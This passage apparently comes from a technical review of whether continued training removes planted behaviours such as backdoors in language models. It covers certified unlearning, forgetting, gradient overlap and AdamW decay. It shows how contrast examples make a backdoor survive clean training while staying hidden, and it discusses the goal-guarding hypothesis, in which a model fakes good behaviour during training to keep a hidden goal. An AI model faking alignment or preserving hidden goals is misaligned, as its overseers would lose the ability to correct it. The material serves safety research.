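The guarantee requires the original training to have used the same kind of noise. It also requires computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step and keeping the weights within a ball. Language model developers normally do none of these things.

### Beyond convex losses

In 2022 Altschuler and Talwar thought that convexity was probably essential. When a loss has several low points, two nearby models can lie on either side of a boundary between them, and a training step then moves the models apart, towards different low points. Annamalai's *It's Our Loss* (2024) then showed that no theorem of this kind can hold for every loss, using an artificial loss whose gradient writes a record of all the earlier steps into the current weights. The final model then reveals as much as all the intermediate models together.

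Some guarantees still hold for less contrived losses. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, limit how abruptly the gradient can change and keep the weights in a bounded region. The privacy loss then still levels off, but later and at a higher value than in the convex case. The theorem behind Langevin unlearning also covers smooth non-convex losses, but the rate it guarantees is too slow to be useful. With weights confined to a ball of radius 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.14 per step, the bound contains a factor of about 10⁸⁷.

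*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that places no conditions on the loss or on how the model was originally trained. It clips the gradient, shortening it whenever it exceeds a set length. This limits how far a step can push two copies apart, and the method adds enough noise to cover that distance too. In one run, weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 steps, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Ordinary training on the retained data then restored the accuracy. The network, which had only 20,000 weights, reached 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining.

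In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried this method on a larger image model. Its accuracy dropped from 88 percent to below 20 percent and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

They argue that a procedure cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining if its guarantee has to hold for every starting model, including one with random weights. If it quickly turned a trained model into an accurate one, it would have to do almost as well from random weights, and it would then be a faster way to train from scratch. By the same reasoning, a procedure with this kind of guarantee for a language model would remove the benefits of pretraining along with any backdoor.

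Dolgova and Stich avoid much of the loss in accuracy by covering only the likely distance between the trained model and a retrained one, and by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. However, their guarantee depends on that distance, which they estimate from experiments and do not prove.

### How fast ordinary training forgets examples

Most training doesn't deliberately add noise. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested whether models forget individual examples anyway. They trained pairs of models, gave one model in each pair some extra examples at a known point, and then continued training both on the same ordinary data. At intervals they ran a privacy attack, which for image models was membership inference. This attack guesses whether an example was in the training data, mainly from how low the model's loss on it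 is.

For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each extra example appeared ten times. The attack's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) stayed high for many passes through the data, falling to roughly 65 percent only after ten passes, or about 50,000 steps.

Jagielski and colleagues added random secrets to the training data of speech and language models and measured how easily an attacker could guess them. Their measure, exposure, rises by 1 when a secret becomes twice as easy to guess. In the speech model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps after the secrets were removed, making them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, slightly above the level for secrets the model had never seen.

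In a language model with 110 million weights, exposure returned to chance within 10,000 steps. It had only reached 2, compared with 1 for chance, so this is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks.

Examples that appeared more often took longer to fade. Examples seen shortly before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also took longer, because the later steps were too small to undo the examples' effect quickly. These figures depend on the attacks available, and a better attack might detect traces for longer.

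Jagielski and colleagues tested a much more successful attack on a simple classifier trained on pictures of clothing with a fixed batch order. The attacker had the complete training set and the batch order, so they could rerun the training with and without a particular example and check which result matched the real model. For examples seen in the fifth pass, this worked 97 percent of the time even after 95 passes. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to small unpredictable variations in the graphics processors.

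Forgetting in this sense depends on the observer not knowing the randomness used in training. An ordinary attacker, who doesn't know the batch order, can't tell its effects from the example's faint effect, but someone who can replay the order can subtract its effects. In a less controlled setting, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that even the text a language model produces contains detectable traces of its training data and the order of that data.

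A trace that can be detected only by replaying the training does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. A backdoor's trigger rate and the training needed to restore it do not depend on who observes the model. The 97 percent figure therefore shows that the two models differed, but not that a behaviour would survive further training.

Unknown data order can provide the same protection as added noise, at least in a toy problem. Jagielski and colleagues considered SGD that estimates the average of bell-shaped data. If two runs see opposite examples, $v$ and $-v$, and then take $k$ steps on random data, their divergence is at most

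$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much the data vary in each direction. The divergence again falls as $1/k$, but the bound is large if $v$ points in a direction in which the data hardly vary. By analogy, clean data that never contain a trigger may do little to hide what a model learned about it.

Randomness may also fail to help a model forget when the loss is not convex. Jagielski and colleagues ran k-means, which sorts data into a fixed number of groups, on data with three natural clusters but allowed only two groups. A single unusual point determined which clusters the method merged, and adding more data did not change the result.

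### From one example to thousands

Most of these guarantees cover a single example, but a planted behaviour may depend on thousands of examples that all push the weights in the same direction. Together, $S$ examples can move the weights $S$ times as far as one, and the divergence grows with the square of that distance.

In the worked example above, one training example needed about 100 steps before an inspector's best guess was right at most 52.5 percent of the time. For 1,000 poisoned examples in a row, the same guarantee would take about 100 million clean steps, about seventy times as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining. A backdoor might disappear much sooner, but the theorem could not guarantee it.

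Group size matters far less under strong convexity. In Langevin unlearning, the initial bound also grows with $S^2$, but it then decays exponentially. With the same learning rate, curvature and $\alpha$ as before, a group of 1,000 needs only about 14,000 more steps than a single example.

Without convexity, a developer could make the original training differentially private and then extend the guarantee from one example to a group. The noise variance must then grow at least with the square of the group's size. When Koloskova and colleagues tried this on images in 100 classes, accuracy never exceeded 20 percent in 50 passes, even with a much looser guarantee than their own method gave. Their method reached 60 percent after 32 passes. Its guarantee is the same regardless of how many examples the developer wants to remove, because it covers every possible starting model within a fixed radius.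 Dolgova and Stich blame this requirement for the loss of accuracy.

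## Why behaviours that further training never exercises can survive

The guarantees in the previous section depend on noise in every weight, which ordinary training does not add. The only randomness in ordinary training comes from the choice of batches, so the weights move only in directions that the new data supply. A behaviour that depends on other directions may survive any amount of further training.

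### Directions that the new data never touch

The easiest case to analyse is a linear model, whose output is the inner product $w \cdot x$ of its weights $w$ and an input $x$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, the gradient is

$$(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

The gradient for each example is the input multiplied by a number, so each step changes the weights $w$ by a combination of the inputs in the batch. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to every input in the new data, $w \cdot v$ stays the same regardless of the batch order, the learning rate or the number of steps.

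In the other directions the average loss is bowl-shaped. As in the earlier examples, the distance from the minimum in main direction $i$ falls to a fraction $(1 - \eta h_i)^t$ of its starting value after $t$ steps on the full data, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h_i$ is the curvature, which for this loss is the average squared size of the inputs' component in direction $i$. If a feature of size 1 appears in one new input out of a thousand and is at right angles to everything else, the curvature in its direction is 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, its forgetting time scale is then 10,000 steps. If the feature appears in no input at all, the curvature is zero and only weight decay can make the model forget it.

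Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed how much a linear model forgets when it trains to convergence on one task after another, in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They assume that a single set of weights could solve all the tasks. Training on each new task finds the weights closest to the starting point among all those that fit the task perfectly. A hidden backdoor satisfies their assumption, since one model can answer normally without the trigger and misbehave with it. If the backdoored model already fits the clean data perfectly, training changes nothing because the model's current weights are the closest solution.

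Evron and colleagues proved that a model trained on two tasks in turn is certain to keep the first, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. At 0 degrees, training on the second task also trains the first, and at 90 degrees it doesn't affect the first. At angles in between, it disrupts the first task without fully correcting the errors this causes. According to their formula, the worst case after a single pass is at 45 degrees.

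If the data change gradually, a model can forget an old task even when the last task is at 90 degrees to it. Training directly on the last task does no damage to the old one. But if the model first trains on nine intermediate tasks, each turned 9 degrees from the one before, its error on the old task can reach 0.88, where 1 is the worst possible. Evron and colleagues proved that some sequences of tasks make a linear model forget almost everything.

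Random task orders are much safer. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that when tasks are randomly ordered, average forgetting falls at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of tasks, up to a constant, however many weights the model has. This holds even if no task is repeated. The model could still lose a particular behaviour, because the result only limits average forgetting.

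Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the idea of a closest solution to a class of deep networks, assuming a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. In a deep network, the solutions to a task can form a curved or broken-up region, and going back and forth between tasks may never lead to weights that solve them all. They found catastrophic forgetting in an example with only four weights and two tasks, which shows that a guarantee that holds for linear models can fail for even a tiny nonlinear one.

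### Gradient overlap

A similar rule holds approximately for any model over a single step. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be a loss that is low as long as the model shows the old behaviour, let $g_{\text{old}}$ be its gradient, and let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient on the new data. A plain gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, so

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

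A training step reinforces the old behaviour if the gradients of the old and new losses have a positive inner product, and erodes it if the inner product is negative. The more negative the inner product, the faster the erosion. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step raises the old loss by 0.001.

Two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in absolute value, so a large overlap suggests that the old behaviour and the new data use the same parts of the model.

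The rule is not very informative about a behaviour that the model performs almost perfectly, because $g_{\text{old}}$ is then close to zero. In that case it is more useful to track the margin, the difference in log-probability between the old answer and the most likely alternative, because its gradient does not vanish when the model is confident.

Measurements in language models fit the idea that overlap matters. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a model's factual knowledge as a single store where training writes new facts on top of old ones. By this account, the model forgets more when the new facts overlap more with the stored ones or when the learning rate is higher, and less when it held the old fact with a larger margin. In an experiment with 10,000 new facts, ranking four conditions by overlap before training matched their ranking by how much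 the model later forgot. The account does not predict the amount of forgetting in each condition.

Overlap may be smaller in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports the average cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that an artificial task needed. It was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and 0.00008 in one with a billion. The measurement covered only selected neurons in the first layer, but it suggests that training on ordinary text would erase a narrow skill more slowly from a larger model.

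With Adam, the rule has to use the step Adam actually takes, which combines the current gradient with stored earlier ones. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then trained them for 128 steps to sort news by topic. In all 13 runs they analysed step by step, the current gradients overall protected the probability of the old answers, while the stored gradients reduced it.

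Their experiment also shows that a model can retain an ability that its answers no longer reveal. In all 18 runs, the total probability the models gave to the two old answers fell, but in 16 the models became better at telling the two apart. In three runs with one of the models, neither old answer was ever the most probable any more, yet the right one was still more probable than the other on 63 to 81 percent of the test reviews.

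### A backdoor with and without contrast examples

Whether clean training removes a backdoor can depend on how the attacker planted it, as an invented linear example shows. Let $x$ be a clean input and $z$ the same input with the trigger added. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8 because they share most of the prompt. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding $\delta$ to the weights. The strength of the behaviour on an input is the inner product of $\delta$ with that input, and the attacker wants a strength of 1 on $z$.

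Suppose first that the attacker trains only on triggered inputs. The weights then move along $z$, so $\delta = z$. The behaviour has strength 1 on triggered inputs but also 0.8 on clean ones, where it is not supposed to appear. Clean training corrects this by removing the part of $\delta$ that lies along $x$:

$$\delta' = z - 0.8\,x, \qquad \delta' \cdot z = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

Clean training has removed 64 percent of the backdoor without using the trigger, and it cannot remove any more.

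Now suppose the attacker also includes contrast examples, clean inputs with normal answers. The smallest change with strength 1 on $z$ and 0 on $x$ is

$$\delta = \frac{z - 0.8\,x}{0.36}$$

This change is at right angles to $x$, so the model makes no error on clean inputs. The gradient on those inputs is therefore zero, and clean training removes none of the change.

| | Without contrast examples | With contrast examples |
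|---|---|---|
| Strength on clean inputs after planting | 0.8 | 0 |
| Strength on triggered inputs after planting | 1 | 1 |
| Strength on triggered inputs after full clean training | 0.36 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength in the first column falls to 0.67 after 7 steps and 0.37 after 44, then levels off. A tester who saw only the first steps might expect the backdoor to disappear completely.

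If the behaviour shows only when its strength is above 0.5, clean training has hidden the backdoor in the first column. But the backdoor counts as suppressed rather than erased under the definition used here, because training on triggered inputs brings it back in 3 steps, while a model that never had it needs 7 to learn it.

Real clean data contain many different inputs, so the amount that survives in the first column becomes the squared length of the part of $z$ that no combination of those inputs can reproduce. More varied clean data leave less of the backdoor, but they cannot remove a part of the trigger that they never contain. In the second column, the attacker's contrast examples protect the backdoor only against clean inputs of the same kind. Other clean inputs may overlap with $\delta$, and training on them could weaken the backdoor.

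This is only an analogy for language models, where the gradients of the model's output on the two prompts take the place of $x$ and $z$ and change as the model trains. If the analogy holds, backdoors planted with contrast examples should resist clean training better than those planted without them. Contrast examples also keep the backdoor from showing on ordinary prompts, which gives attackers another reason to include them.

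Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrast examples can even be necessary to create a backdoor. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training also included 100,000 contrast examples, which were ordinary lists for other users, the model answered in German on 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for as long on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

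The contrast examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. A small image classifier showed a similar pattern after training on poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, which had a white patch in the corner and were labelled as 7s. The classifier mistook 9.8 percent of other digits with the patch for 7s when the training data had no clean versions of the digits 0 to 4, and 60.5 percent when it had 9,000.

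Clarke and colleagues mixed in the clean data while they were planting the backdoor, so their results do not measure how well it survives later clean training. The results do show that the same kind of clean data could strengthen a backdoor at one stage and fail to remove it at the next.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because a prompt that never appears in training provides no gradient. Even on prompts that do appear, it learns only from the answers the model happens to write.

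Suppose a model chooses between two answers, an old one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1. Let $p$ be the probability of the better answer, and let a single weight control its log-odds. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the better answer, and the weight rises by $\eta(1 - p)$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In simple reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the better answer before training can reward it, so the average rise is only $\eta\, p(1 - p)$. The table shows how many steps it takes for the better answer to reach a probability of one half when $\eta = 0.1$.

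| Starting probability of the better answer | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 31 | 130 |
| 1 percent | 56 | 1,080 |
| 0.1 percent | 79 | 10,100 |

An old behaviour can therefore survive a long time even on prompts used in training, if the model almost never tries anything else. Rich-get-richer dynamics like this are among the ideas in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which is about how the starting model affects the result of reinforcement learning.

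Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For each prompt, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution over the model's answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting distribution, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best distribution, set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. This gives $r - \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{constant}$, and so

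$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp(r/\beta)$$

At the optimum, the odds between two answers are their starting odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. For example, suppose an unwanted answer starts with a probability of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) and its reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are multiplied by $e^{-10}$, and the probability falls to about 0.04 percent. With $\beta = 1$, they are multiplied by only $e^{-1}$, and the probability is still 77 percent. More training would not remove the unwanted answer in the second case, because it is part of the optimum.

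The formula describes where training ends up, if it gets there, and not how fast. It also applies only to prompts that training uses. On other prompts, no reward pushes the unwanted answer down, but developers normally compute the penalty on the same training prompts, so the penalty does not hold the answer in place either. Whether the answer changes there depends on how training on one set of prompts affects another. (A separate question, for the section on safety training, is whether reinforcement learning forgets less overall than supervised training.)

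### Experiments on compatible training

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this directly. They looked for cases where the old behaviour and a different one agree on all the training prompts but disagree on the test prompts. Training in these cases is compatible with the old behaviour because it never directly corrects it. The Sleeper Agents experiment had the same structure, but it planted the old behaviour, while the Redwood team mostly used one the model already had, its habit of following instructions.

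In one experiment, a model initially answered in English or Spanish as directed by a tag in the prompt. Every training prompt then had the English tag, and the model answered in English. The test prompts had the Spanish tag. If the model learned only what the training examples required, it would still answer those prompts in Spanish.

The main model was a version of Qwen with 235 billion weights, usually trained with LoRA. The team compared supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. They measured how many steps the old behaviour took to fall to 50 percent on the test prompts. They required the trained model to keep more than 90 percent of its original score on a general-knowledge test, and later added similar requirements for reasoning and instruction-following.

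The old behaviour often changed, even though in the team's main examples the model had already behaved as wanted on at least 95 percent of the training prompts. In the language experiment, the model began to answer in English despite the Spanish tag. In another experiment, training on correct solutions to school mathematics problems made the model solve problems correctly even when the prompt told it to play a careless student and make a mistake.

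Fine-tuning on another model's answers worked best. That other model would have followed the instructions in the test prompts, so copying does not explain the result. The change also happened more easily at high learning rates (discussed in a later section).

Small differences between experiments could reverse the result, as these examples from the team's tests show.

| Instruction in training prompts | Instruction in test prompts | Did the model stop following the test instruction? |
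|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | No |
| Answer in English, French or German, varying by prompt | Answer in Spanish | No |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, varying by prompt | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |

The third row fits the linear model fairly well. Training keeps exercising the language model's ability to read the tag when the right answer depends on it, but the model can ignore a tag that always means some form of English. The other differences are harder to explain. The Redwood researchers suggested that Qwen's larger amount of English training data might explain the difference between the first two rows, but did not find that explanation very satisfying.

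The old behaviour was especially likely to change when training and test prompts differed only in a switch. For example, prompts told the model to write like a child if the flag was 0 and like an academic if it was 1, and then gave the flag as "flag=0" or "flag=1". After training with the flag always at 0, models almost always wrote like a child at both settings, even when the team mixed in general instruction-following examples. In other runs, such unrelated examples made up 90 percent of the training data, and most of those runs needed more steps in total but fewer relevant examples.

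The wording of the prompt also mattered in a related experiment, in which the team trained a smaller Qwen model on examples of cheating at programming and writing tasks. A flag in each training prompt allowed the cheating, and the team hoped the model would not cheat when the flag forbade it. The model still cheated when the test prompt differed from the training prompt only in the flag's value, but it cheated much less when the team reworded or removed the text around the flag. This is what one would expect if overlap between gradients carries a change from one prompt to another, since prompts that look more alike presumably have more similar gradients.

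These experiments are evidence against reading the linear example to mean that anything training does not exercise stays unchanged. They are weaker evidence about erasure, because a model that stops following an instruction on the test prompts meets only the absence standard and may need very little training to start again. Following an instruction in the prompt may also be easier to disturb than a backdoor trained into the weights.

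### Generalisation and the limits of theory

Training can reach prompts it never uses because a model does not store a separate answer for each one. If a step on prompt $x$ changes weights that also affect prompt $z$, the output on $z$ changes too. For a model with a single output $f$ and loss $\ell$, a small gradient step on $x$ gives

$$\Delta f(z) \approx -\eta\; \big(\nabla f(z) \cdot \nabla f(x)\big)\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)}$$

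where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The inner product measures how strongly a change on one prompt carries over to the other. In the linear backdoor example it is the cosine, 0.8, and stays the same forever. In a neural network it depends on all the weights and changes as they change.

Training data do not determine how a model behaves on prompts that training never uses. *Norms at a Price* (2026) points out that training cannot distinguish between two models that behave identically on everything it scores, however differently they behave elsewhere. Which of the two it produces depends on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. The paper argues that this matters most for AI agents, which work through long sequences of actions, because the number of possible situations grows far too fast for training to cover.

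One could try to measure the carry-over at the start of training and use it to predict the rest. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, did this for individual facts in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They nudged the weights in several directions and recorded how each fact's margin changed. For other small changes to the weights, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of at least 0.974 at their standard learning rate.

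This accuracy did not carry over to whole training runs. Su and Zhang had registered five predictions about forgetting in advance, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times as large as any they had used to check their method. The method also needed plain SGD, because with Adam the effects of the nudges were no longer proportional to the size of the nudges after about ten steps.

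Su and Zhang proved that no local measurement can close this gap without further assumptions. Two smooth systems can agree exactly near the starting point, including in every derivative up to any chosen order, and still behave completely differently after two steps. Su and Zhang could still compute a limit on the chance of forgetting for facts whose measured responses changed little relative to their margin during a trial run. The limit held in every condition they tested, though most of these runs lasted only 40 steps.

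The Redwood researchers considered several explanations for their results. The simplest is regularisation, a pressure towards small weights. Suppose the output is $a + bs$, where $s$ is 1 for an English tag and −1 for a Spanish one, and a positive output means English. A model that follows the tag might have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If every training prompt has $s = 1$, training only requires that $a + b = 1$, and the smallest weights that do so are $a = b = 0.5$. The output for a Spanish tag then moves from −1 to 0, so the model no longer prefers Spanish. However, this does not explain why the ability to read the tag should fade faster than other abilities that the training did not use.

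Another explanation is that ignoring the tag helps the model predict the training answers slightly better. This explanation is incomplete, because the model sometimes started ignoring the tag even when it trained on its own answers. If answers come from the model's current distribution, the average gradient is zero, so no change would improve its predictions on average. But a fixed set of answers is only a sample, and the model moves away from the distribution that produced it as it trains. Small random steps could therefore add up, but this does not explain why they would lead the model to ignore the tag. The researchers concluded that a short general theory probably does not exist.

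The effect of model size is also unsettled. The overlap measurements in *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggest that unrelated training affects larger models less, but in the Redwood experiments, compatible training changed the old behaviour more often in larger models. The two results concern different kinds of behaviour, a narrow artificial task and a general habit of following instructions, and the prompts in the Redwood experiments were deliberately similar, so neither result alone justifies a general claim about size.

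Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict generalisation from the whole history of training. They trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the environment strongly influenced what the agents pursued there, and goals learned early could persist and affect those learned later. Brown and Young propose a method, latent policy gradients, to explain these patterns. Their results suggest that predicting behaviour on new inputs requires knowing about earlier training as well as the latest round.

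### Models that behave well to keep their goals

In all the examples so far, people chose training data that happened not to correct the old behaviour. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could create the same situation itself. Suppose a model has learned a goal its developer does not want, understands that it is in training, and expects training to change whatever scores badly. It then has a reason to behave well during training and pursue its own goal later. Its behaviour would match what the developer wants on every training prompt, so no example would correct the goal directly. The goal-guarding hypothesis is the claim that this strategy would preserve the goal.

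The main objection is that training can still change the weights of a model that already behaves well. The Redwood experiments show that an old behaviour can change even when the model already does what training rewards. If a model behaves well only after working out that this serves its hidden goal, it uses that reasoning on every prompt, so training has a chance to alter it. The model might learn to reach the same answers more directly, and the hidden goal might then fade.

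It might also do the opposite, because reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote before a high-scoring answer more likely, and that could include reasoning about the hidden goal. The models in the Redwood experiments were not trying to protect anything, whereas a model with a goal to protect might look for ways to stop the change from spreading. So the experiments show that the strategy can fail, but not how often it would fail for a model actively pursuing it.

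## How optimizer settings fix the speed of forgetting

In the linear model of the previous section, only weight decay can change a direction that the new data do not use. The learning rate and the weight decay setting determine how fast this happens, so the speed can be calculated without knowing anything about the behaviour. By this calculation, weight decay erases almost all of the earliest updates over a long pretraining run but has almost no effect over an ordinary fine-tuning run.

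### How an update fades

Most developers pretrain language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. For a single weight the rule is

$$w_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\hat g_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\hat g_t$ is the gradient after Adam has averaged and rescaled it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used this rule to work out how much of each update is left at the end of training. After two steps the weight is

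$$w_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\,w_0 \;-\; (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1\hat g_1 \;-\; \eta_2\hat g_2$$

The second step has shrunk the first update slightly, and both steps have shrunk the starting weight. After $T$ steps,

$$w_T = d_{0,T}\,w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_{t,T}\,\eta_t\,\hat g_t, \qquad d_{t,T} = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

The product $d_{t,T}$ is the fraction of update $t$ that remains in the final weight. Since $\ln(1-x)$ is never more than $-x$, the product is at most $\exp(-\lambda\sum_i \eta_i)$, where the sum covers the steps after $t$. With an average learning rate of $\bar\eta$, the product falls below any fraction $\varepsilon$ within $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(\lambda\bar\eta)$ steps.

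At a constant learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the forgetting time scale is $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. For example, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, the time scale is 50,000 steps, and an update shrinks to 1 percent of its original size after about 230,000 steps.

The bowl-shaped loss gave the same formula, with the curvature in place of $\lambda$. For plain SGD, the formulas match because weight decay adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so no direction is completely flat. If two copies of a model received identical gradient updates from some point on, the gap between their weights would shrink by exactly the factor $d$. But the gradient depends on the weights, so two different copies normally receive different updates, which can keep the gap from closing.

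### The weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, rewrote the same rule as

$$w_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,q_t, \qquad q_t = -\hat g_t/\lambda$$

In AdamW, the weights are an exponential moving average of past updates, and an update fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Similarly, if you track recent temperatures by adding 1 percent of today's temperature to 99 percent of yesterday's average, a hot day fades from the average over about 100 days.

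Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which changes each update's share of the final average. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) give that share for update $t$ as $\eta_t\lambda\, d_{t,T}$. The table applies their formula to two invented runs of equal length, one with a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate falls linearly to zero. In both runs, the learning rate times the weight decay, summed over all updates, is 15.

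| Part of the run | Share with a constant rate | Share with a rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.06 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 to 80 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent |
| 80 to 90 percent | 17 percent | 31 percent |
| Last tenth | 78 percent | 14 percent |

When the learning rate falls, the late steps add less to the weights and also remove less of what was there.

Bergsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 610 million weights. After training, they measured the model's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. With a learning rate that stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its peak, the model fitted the last batches unusually well. With a rate that fell to zero, the batches it fitted best came slightly before the end.

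*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the AdamW time scale is the main influence on the shape of this curve. The paper's method for predicting the curve must also correct for how far into training each batch came, so an update's share in the average does not fully determine how well the model fits the batch that produced it.

Developers can also use the time scale to choose the weight decay. For models trained on the same data many times, Wang and Aitchison found that the best time scale was a roughly constant number of passes through the data. For pretraining, which usually makes only one pass, *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) expresses the time scale as a fraction of the whole run. The best fraction fell from about 1 for a model trained on one token per weight to about 0.01 for one trained on 1,000.

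A small model trained on a lot of data therefore works best when it forgets early updates quickly relative to the length of the run. Bergsma and colleagues chose these settings to get the lowest loss, and the forgetting is a side effect. They calculated their fractions from the peak learning rate. Because the rate then fell to zero, the final weights averaged over more of the run than the fractions suggest.

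### How quickly models forget test questions

Bordt and colleagues tested whether a model still benefits at the end of training from test questions that leaked into its training data. They deliberately added such questions and measured how long the advantage lasted.

The researchers took questions from seven standard tests, removed near-duplicates, and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data for comparison. They added each of the others to the training data between 4 and 144 times. They measured training in portions of about 20 tokens per weight, the amount recommended by a rule named after the Chinchilla language model. For their smallest model, with 124 million weights, one portion was about 2.5 billion tokens. After one portion with questions scattered throughout, this model correctly answered 42 percent of the unseen questions and 96 percent of those it had seen 144 times.

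In the test of forgetting, the small model trained on one portion of ordinary text, then on a second portion with the questions added, and then on fresh text. After one further portion, it still did better on the questions it had seen, even those it had seen only four times. After five further portions, the advantage in accuracy was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

Fresh text was essential to the forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues instead continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the model's loss on the old questions stayed lower than on unseen ones. Weight decay works the same way whether the text is repeated or fresh, so it cannot explain the difference. A possible explanation, based on the linear model, is that a small set of repeated texts covers fewer directions than a constant supply of new ones.

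When questions were scattered at random throughout training, the model remembered early questions least. It remembered questions best when their repetitions happened to be spread evenly over the run, even better than when the repetitions were concentrated near the end.

Bordt and colleagues then tested larger models, starting from partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They added the questions from four tests, four times each, and continued pretraining.

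| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy from the added questions | 15 points | 17 points |
| Further training, as a share of what remained | 1 percent | 13 percent |
| Further training, in steps | about 3,500 | about 25,000 |
| Share of the gain lost | 96 percent | 87 percent |

Bordt and colleagues compared two models, one with 5.9 times as many weights as the other. The models' forgetting curves nearly coincided when the larger one had been trained on 5.9 times as many tokens as the smaller. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it agrees with the finding in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that gradients from ordinary text overlap less with a narrow skill in larger models.

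To test the effect of weight decay directly, they continued training the small model from just after it had seen the questions, using four weight decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget much faster. They followed the model for 62,500 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, but for only 120 at the strongest setting. At all four settings, the effect of the questions faded faster than the product $d$. Without any weight decay, the model still forgot, though somewhat more slowly, and after five further portions it kept a statistically significant advantage on questions it had seen 144 times.

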